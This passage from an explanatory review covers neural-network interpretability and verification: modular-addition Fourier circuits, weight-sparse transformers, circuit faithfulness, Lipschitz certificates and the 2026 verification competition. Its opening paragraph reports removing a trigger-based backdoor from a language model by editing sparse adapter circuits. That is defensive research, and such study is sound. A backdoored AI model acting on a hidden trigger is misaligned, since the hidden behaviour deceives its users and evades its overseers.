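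| All 26 | 41% | 3% | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Sparse activation made the circuits much smaller at the same rank. With adapters in nine layers, it also let the researchers remove the backdoor with almost no other damage. With adapters in every layer, ordinary LoRA's median score was as good, but one of its training runs scored only 0.21.

This editing worked even though Masiak and colleagues did not interpret the individual units. They also had to know the trigger, since their method compares prompts with and without it. The circuit they found may not be the only one, because when they confined the backdoor to known units, they found signs that several circuits could each produce it.

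### Addition on a circle

Low rank leaves the choice of basis open, whereas Fourier waves are a specific basis. Researchers have shown in detail that networks compute with these waves on one task, modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number P, as on a clock face. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a one-layer transformer does this for P = 113.

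1. Turn each number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P for some whole number k, and represent it by cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. Combine the two numbers using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.
4. Add up the scores from several frequencies k.

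When P = 5, the sum 3 + 4 has remainder 2. With k = 1, each increase of 1 is a turn of 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The identities give a cosine of (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809 and a sine of 0.588. These are the coordinates of 144 degrees, the position of 2.

| Answer c | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
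| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Adding the second frequency widens the correct answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5. The extra frequencies matter more for P = 113, because with only one frequency, the closest wrong answers score 0.998.

The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used the function frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the highest possible was 56. A low-pass filter with a cutoff of 13 would have removed all five. The task also gives no reason to prefer low frequencies. Because the modulus, 113, is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any one of these frequencies into any other and leaves the addition problem unchanged.

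### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues did not build the circle into this network. They trained an ordinary small transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, and it got nearly all the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. This delayed jump in accuracy is called grokking.

They then checked the explanation in several ways. The matrix that turns the MLP's activations into output scores had an approximate rank of 10, with one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies, and the remainder made up less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. After they projected the activations onto these ten directions, the formulas for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Replacing the network's output scores with a fitted sum of cosines lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷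 to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved performance.

This meets the strict standard for interpretability, because the explanation predicted what removing each part would do. Knowing only that the matrix has rank 10 would not have been enough, because any ten directions that span the same space reproduce it equally well. The waves are the interpretable choice because the trigonometric identities give each one a role in the computation.

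Such a complete explanation is rare, and it doesn't necessarily apply to other networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms "specific to the modular addition task". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings produced different circuits even on that task. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar periodic features in a model that adds numbers shown as images.

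A designer who knows the circuit a network learns can build it into the architecture. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the Fourier solution, found through interpretability research, as its prior. It proposes architectures that can learn little else, with the aim of skipping the memorisation stage.

### Numbers in language models

Language models also represent numbers with periodic features. If we list a model's vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 and apply a Fourier transform along the list, spikes appear at periods of 2, 5 and 10. Several studies took such spikes as evidence that a model had learned modular structure, and some identified addition circuits that use the periodic features.

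*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the spikes are weak evidence, because they appear in every language model examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. The paper then tests whether a linear classifier can read a number's remainder from its vector. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for models with about 300 million parameters, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. Gated DeltaNet and the LSTM are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time.

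| Source of the vectors | Period-10 spike | Remainder after dividing by 2 | Remainder after dividing by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Yes | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM | Yes, larger than the transformer's | Chance | Chance |
| Number counts | Yes | Chance | Chance |

A spike can exist without usable structure. Suppose a model represents each number n by a single value. If even numbers are 0 and odd numbers are 1, a threshold of 0.5 separates them. If instead the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 become 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21, the values for odd numbers are still 1 higher on average than those for even numbers, so the spike at period 2 is exactly as large, but no threshold separates odd from even. Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for reading off the remainder.

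The training data determined which kind of representation appeared. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appeared, the spikes remained but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. A successful classifier shows only that the information is present. Showing that the model uses it for arithmetic requires intervening on the model, as Nanda and colleagues did.

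Researchers also disagree about how language models reason about cycles such as days and months. Earlier work found that models represent these on circles, which suggests that they calculate by rotating around them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) argues that Llama, Meta's language model, uses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts. If so, a circular representation is weak evidence that a model calculates by rotation.

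### A simple path to complicated weights

Modular arithmetic also shows that reading weights one matrix at a time can be misleading. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu (2025) trained transformers of three sizes, each with five strengths of weight decay, to compute x + y, xy and x² + y² modulo 97. Xu saved all of a network's weights as a single vector throughout training and found the main directions in which it changed. Two to six directions were enough to rebuild a network with at least 95% of its original accuracy on each task.

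The individual matrices looked very different. Capturing 90% of the energy in a matrix's total change took about half of its full rank. Cutting every change to rank 64 (half the full rank in the smaller networks and a quarter in the largest) reduced average accuracy to between 3% and 87%. Accuracy generally fell further with stronger weight decay. At rank 50, the matrices kept about 88% of the energy, but accuracy was near chance.

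Weights can follow a simple path even when the matrices have full rank. For example, if every training step adds a small multiple of the identity to a 100 by 100 matrix, the weights move along a straight line, but the total change has rank 100. The result also fits the rank-10 map that Nanda and colleagues found, because that map is the product of two matrices, and a product can have a lower rank than either of them.

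The low-dimensional path explains less than it may seem to. A single direction, the straight line from the starting weights to the final ones, is enough to rebuild any trained network perfectly. In Xu's largest network, such a direction is a list of up to 2.2 million numbers, so having five such directions doesn't make the network easier for a person to understand.

The more useful finding is that someone who inspects only the strongest singular directions of each matrix can miss the algorithm, because weaker directions in different matrices work together. Xu could still separate the tasks by looking across all the matrices at once. Removing the ten directions in weight space that most affected addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 points and changed accuracy on the other tasks by less than one point.

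### Weight-sparse transformers

Sparsity is the best test of whether a prior can make a network easier to understand, because researchers have imposed it for that purpose and measured the result. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron connected to only a few others.

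Researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to compare sparse and dense models, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string in code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average value. At the same overall loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Removing a circuit severely harmed performance on its task.

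The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

A second circuit provides better evidence that such explanations are useful. It detects whether a list in the code is nested inside another list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so two open brackets among 20 tokens give the same average as one among 10. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted, before seeing it happen, that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

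The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing those that looked simplest and spending about a day on each. They describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability, since a small circuit can still contain parts nobody understands.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, which one of the researchers calls "a terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks its circuits and improves its predictions, but Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes this as a remaining challenge.

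One way around the inefficiency of sparse models is to train one alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps that translate between their activations. When Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model's probability of writing a single quotation mark rose steeply. They regard these results as preliminary.

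### Do the circuits describe the network?

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on short stories and three language tasks. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of the tasks, but only some did on the third. Drori then tested whether the circuits reflected what the full model was doing.

In one test, the search found a circuit for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit had about 30 units and was over 95% accurate, while the circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 units. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled the behaviour from unrelated parts. Some units also responded differently when the rest of the network was removed. One responded negatively to female names inside a circuit but positively to male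 names in the complete model.

Another test used sentences with two names, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender. The search often found this shortcut, which always fails when both names have the same gender. The complete model chose correctly 81% of the time in those cases, so it must have used a different method.

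Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. The criticism doesn't apply equally to all of the original results. Drori set the removed units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages, and Drori acknowledges that using averages may give more faithful circuits. The criticism also doesn't apply to the failure on long lists, because that failure occurred in the complete model.

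Tools applied after training have similar problems. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small model with a known mechanism, that one popular tool, the cross-layer transcoder, can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations. The resulting explanation matches the model's behaviour but misdescribes how the model produces it.

### Reading single weights and neurons

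Interpreting weights one at a time avoids the search for circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights from trained models and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "the current word is import or from". To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and restored it only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply recovered no more than 25%. The table counts only rules that passed reliably on new text.

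| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training made single weights much easier to describe, though most nonzero weights still had no reliable rule. The rules are also limited to patterns in nearby words, and they predict when a weight matters but not what it computes.

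A designer can instead make the activations sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. A language model described each neuron and then used the description to predict which passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model, 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss, and 66.7% for a dense model with the same width, where guessing would give 50%. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model to reach the same loss.

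The descriptions also helped with editing the model. One neuron responded to signs of hunger, and setting it to a strongly negative value made the model much less likely to predict "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to".

It is less clear how much of this structure a designer has to build in. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoder features. Circuits can therefore be sparse without a sparsity prior, though this doesn't make each neuron's meaning clear.

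### Can people use the explanations?

Most of the scores in these studies came from language models. Korznikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which such scores agreed closely with human ratings of neurons. But a person can agree with the description of a neuron and still be unable to predict what the network will do. Readable parts can also make people too confident in a network. This happened with the image classifier whose gradients looked like cats but which failed under a stronger attack.

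Experiments suggest that a model's simplicity helps people with some tasks but not others. In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices using a simple statistical model. Every participant saw the same predictions, but the model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its workings were either visible or hidden. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see the workings of either model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

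## Does built-in structure make a network easier to verify?

Proving that a network has a given property does not require understanding the network, but the computation must be short enough to finish. Built-in structure could shorten it, or let a fast method prove a stronger guarantee.

### What a verifier does

A verifier takes a network, a condition on its outputs, and a set of permitted inputs, such as all images close to a given one. It proves that the condition holds for every permitted input, finds one that violates it, or stops without an answer.

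Exact methods rely on a ReLU being linear on either side of zero. A neuron is unstable if its input can be positive for some permitted images and negative for others, and the verifier treats the two signs as separate cases. Once every sign is fixed, the whole network is linear and easy to check, but n unstable neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has 300 neurons, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

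Bounding methods avoid the separate cases by passing ranges of values through the network. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals |x|, and x lies between −1 and 1. Each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, so a simple bounding method concludes that the output is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two ReLUs are never both positive. The bound is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.5, but treating positive and negative x separately does prove it. The best verifiers combine the two approaches by computing bounds, splitting a neuron into two cases if the bounds are inconclusive, and repeating.

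### The product bound

A much cheaper method bounds the network's Lipschitz constant L. A matrix lengthens a change in its input by at most its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. A ReLU never lengthens a change, because max(0, a) and max(0, b) are never further apart than a and b. A change of length r therefore has length at most σ₁r after a first matrix with spectral norm σ₁, at most σ₂σ₁r after the second, and so on. For K matrices,

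L ≤ σ₁σ₂⋯σ_K.

If a network has two matrices with spectral norms 2 and 3 and a ReLU between them, its Lipschitz constant L is at most 6. Changing the input by a distance r then moves the vector of class scores by at most 6r. The gap between two scores changes by at most √2 × 6r, with the worst case occurring when one falls as much as the other rises. If the winning class leads the runner-up by 1.2, the label cannot change so long as r is below 1.2/(6√2), or about 0.14. As Brau and colleagues point out, such a certificate requires only one run of the network.

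The bound can be very loose because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first matrix has 2 and 0.1 on its diagonal, the second has 0.1 and 3, and all other entries are zero. The spectral norms are again 2 and 3, but the network multiplies the size of a change by at most 0.3. With the true constant, the same lead of 1.2 would certify a radius of 2.8.

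This looseness compounds with depth. If the bound overestimates each layer's effect by a factor of 2, after ten layers it is 1,024 times too large, and the certified radius is 1,024 times too small.

### What low rank changes

Truncating a matrix to low rank keeps its largest singular value, so the product bound stays the same. In the example, the rank-one versions of the two matrices have diagonals (2, 0) and (0, 3). Each matrix zeroes the only coordinate the other keeps, so the network's output is now the same for every input, but the bound is still 6. The bound covers only matrices and ReLUs, so it leaves out the growth through batch normalisation that Soleymani and colleagues proved.

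Low rank can help exact verification methods by reducing the number of cases they may have to check. If the first layer has rank r, its neurons depend on the input through only r numbers. Each neuron switches on or off along a flat cut through this r-dimensional space, and n cuts divide the space into at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, r) pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cuts from n. With 300 neurons and rank 2, the layer has at most 45,151 on/off combinations instead of 2³⁰⁰. At rank 10 the limit is already above 10¹⁸, and later layers add more cases, so low rank helps much only at ranks far below those of the networks in earlier sections.

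### Layers built for certification

Orthogonal matrices suit the product bound best. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing the input's length, so all its singular values are 1, and a stack of such layers has a product bound of 1 at any depth. Orthogonality is close to the opposite of a low-rank prior, because an orthogonal matrix has full rank and its approximate rank at a 90% threshold is 90% of its width.

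Brau and colleagues describe several ways to impose orthogonality. The soft version penalizes ‖WᵀW − I‖². This penalty resembles the one Schotthöfer and colleagues used on low-rank networks, but theirs left the overall scale of the singular values free, so it did not limit the Lipschitz constant. The hard version computes W from unconstrained numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, W can be the rotation by an angle t, and training can change t freely.

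A third approach corrects each training step so that the matrix stays orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used it in *LipNeXt* to train the largest networks of this kind so far. Each LipNeXt block multiplies the channels by orthogonal matrices, shifts some channels by one pixel so that neighbouring pixels mix, and takes the absolute value of some channels. None of these steps can enlarge a change in the input.

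The table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at the stated radius.

| Data | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 0.14 | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | 0.42 | 81.5% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with synthetic images | 512 million | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
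| ImageNet | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255, the usual limit for attacks, gives a change of length 1.74. That is 12 times the smallest radius in the table, so these figures cannot be compared with the robust accuracies reported for adversarial training.

The guarantee also lowers accuracy a lot. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly, while an ordinary vision transformer with 22 million parameters reached 79.8%. Size does help. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. But BRONet, an earlier network with only 86 million parameters, was trained with extra synthetic images and certified 40.7% of ImageNet images at radius 0.14, half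 a point less than LipNeXt.

### Certificates and frequency

Frequency structure makes it practical to control the spectral norm of a convolution. If the edges of the image wrap around, the Fourier transform splits the convolution into a separate small matrix for each frequency, and the layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. For a layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 image, the transform replaces a matrix with 65,536 rows and columns with 1,024 matrices of 64 by 64. Several of the methods Brau and colleagues list make each small matrix orthogonal, which makes the whole layer orthogonal.

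This technique does not favor low frequencies. A blur with weights (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) multiplies a constant signal by 1 and the highest-frequency wave by 0, so its spectral norm is 1. Adding it to a network therefore leaves the product bound unchanged, as truncation does. Orthogonal layers cannot be low-pass filters, because they must pass every frequency at full strength. Hu and Fredrikson's group proved that a single-channel filter with wrapped edges preserves the length of every image only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The group therefore uses shifts instead of learned filters.

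Low function frequency, by contrast, limits the Lipschitz constant directly. The steepest slope of a sin(ωx) is aω, and for a sum of waves the constant is at most the sum of these slopes. Of the two hypothetical detectors from the start, the one that returns the sine of 1,000 times the average has a Lipschitz constant of 500, although it reads only the lowest input frequency, while the one that reads only the highest has a constant of 0.2. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) studies this link between sensitivity and frequency in more depth. A certificate based on this link requires a proven limit on the network's function frequencies, which sampling the output along a few paths cannot provide.

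### Transformers

Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its scores are products of two functions of the input, so they behave like x², whose slope grows without limit. Transformers also add each block's output to its input, which can double the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant at every layer, even when each block has a constant of 1.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) scaled down the attention scores, replaced the sum of input and output with a weighted average, removed the normalisation layers and capped the spectral norm of every weight matrix throughout training. The table compares the next-token accuracy of 145-million-parameter models.

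| Model | Bound on Lipschitz constant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 39.4% |
| Tightly capped weights | 10 | 21.2% |
| Loosely capped weights | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The third model matched the ordinary one after training on four times as much text, but its bound is useless as a certificate. The bound is also probably very loose, because global bounds like this multiply worst cases that may never occur together. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer.

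Smaller networks did better. Newhouse and colleagues trained a two-million-parameter transformer on Shakespeare with a bound below 2. Its loss was lower than that of a published baseline, though they caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. On CIFAR-10, a simple network with a bound of 15.2 matched the 45% clean accuracy of one with a bound of 7,619 and kept more of that accuracy under adversarial attack.

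### Training for easier verification

Exact verifiers benefit from a different kind of structure. They split only unstable neurons into cases, so they have fewer cases to check when a network has few such neurons. Kai Xiao and colleagues at MIT reported in 2018 that sparse weights made some previously intractable verification problems solvable. Penalising unstable neurons during training then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

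The difficulty of verification depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. A neuron whose value z is always positive needs no split, but z can also be written as max(0, z − t) − max(0, t − z) + t for any number t. If t lies within the range of z, this version has two unstable neurons. ReluSplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks, uses networks rewritten in this way to make them harder to verify without changing what they compute.

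Certified training goes further and includes a verifier's bounds in the training loss, so that these bounds are tight for the finished network. Konstantin Kaulen trained six such networks for the 2026 competition and ran a leading verifier on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of the networks.

| Data and limit per pixel value | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished |
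|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At the 2/255 limit, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but it may not be less robust. If every unfinished case turned out to be safe, the wide network's certified accuracy would be 74.6% and the standard network's 72.6%. The wide network's unfinished cases alone took the equivalent of more than 16 days on one machine.

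### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier, whatever its structure. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, no change to the input shorter than the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the certified radius is 0.64. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because p is estimated from a limited number of copies, and each answer requires many runs of the network.

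A low-rank prior can enlarge the region that such a certificate covers. In 2023 Samuel Pfrommer, Brendon Anderson and Somayeh Sojoudi proposed projecting each image onto a low-dimensional approximation of the data before adding the noise. If P is a projection onto a flat subspace, the part of a change δ that P removes never reaches the classifier, so the certificate covers every δ for which Pδ is shorter than 0.64, however long δ itself is.

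In experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, classifiers without the projection were vulnerable to changes that the projection removes. The reported certified regions were also many orders of magnitude larger in volume than those of earlier methods. But volume exaggerates differences in high dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, increasing the radius of a ball by 1% multiplies its volume by about 19 trillion. In the directions that the projection keeps, the guarantee still extends only to the ordinary radius.

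The method assumes that the deleted directions do not matter for the correct label. If they do matter, the certificate is still valid, but it guarantees that the classifier's prediction will stay the same under changes that should alter it. Balestriero and LeCun's experiment on TinyImageNet, where the low-variance directions were more useful, shows that this can happen with real photographs.

The same argument works if P is a low-pass filter. The certificate then allows unlimited changes above the cutoff frequency.

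### Turning an explanation into a proof

The methods so far don't require understanding what a network does. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding a model makes proofs about its performance shorter. The study trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and to copy the number with the most attention. The matrix that determines the attention is almost rank one, with a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second of about 13.

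Gross and colleagues then proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter one checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and uses a convexity argument to cover the rest. Still shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. The last column of the table counts the free numbers that a proof leaves unexplained, so a lower count means more understanding.

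| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| More of the explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank approximation of attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

Using the structure of the model cut the verification work by a factor of about four million and lost less than five percentage points. Going further saved much less work and lost many more points. Across all 102 kinds of proof tried, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.

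Low rank did help here. Proofs that treat the attention matrix as rank one gave tighter bounds for models whose matrix was closer to rank one. In the clearest case, this closeness explained 41% of the variation in the bounds. But training produced this structure without anyone building it in, and the researchers had to find out what the one strong direction meant before they could use it.

Compounding errors were a problem in these proofs too. The attention matrix is a product of several other matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each one separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound became useless, even though the actual error was small. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. The proofs also covered only models without MLP or normalisation layers.

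*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of any causal explanation of a network, since a false or vague explanation gives a weak bound or a long proof. It lists later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) that uses the method. Few networks have an explanation as complete as the one for modular addition, which limits the test's use.

### The 2026 verification competition

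The yearly verification competition gives the best picture of what general-purpose verifiers can handle. In 2025, eight teams took part and the main track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks, with 3,373 problems.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A simple verifier that never splits a problem into cases solved 46%, so many of the problems are fairly easy. The benchmark designers also chose problems they thought verifiers might manage, so the 94% is not a success rate for networks in general use.

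A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, because the number of inputs that can vary also matters. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but just two inputs. The residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where every pixel can change, have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their problems allow changes of only 1/255 per pixel value.

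Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed verifier had 94. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### What a proof covers

A proof covers only the specified property. A robustness certificate, for example, shows that a label is stable, but the label may still be wrong. If a classifier mistakes a lorry for a car, a certificate for that image guarantees the same mistake on every sufficiently similar image.

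Many properties people care about have no exact definition. One competition benchmark uses a filter that should recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. Nobody can list every way of asking, so the designers generated rewordings of known questions, converted them to vectors and drew a box around each group. A verifier can prove that the filter classifies every point in a box correctly, but a new wording may fall outside every box.

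Another benchmark tests a network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula can determine how far away a vehicle in a picture appears to be, so the benchmark uses a second network to estimate it. The verifier proves that this estimate stays close to the requested distance. If the second network misjudges the picture, the vehicle appears at the wrong distance even though the proof is valid.
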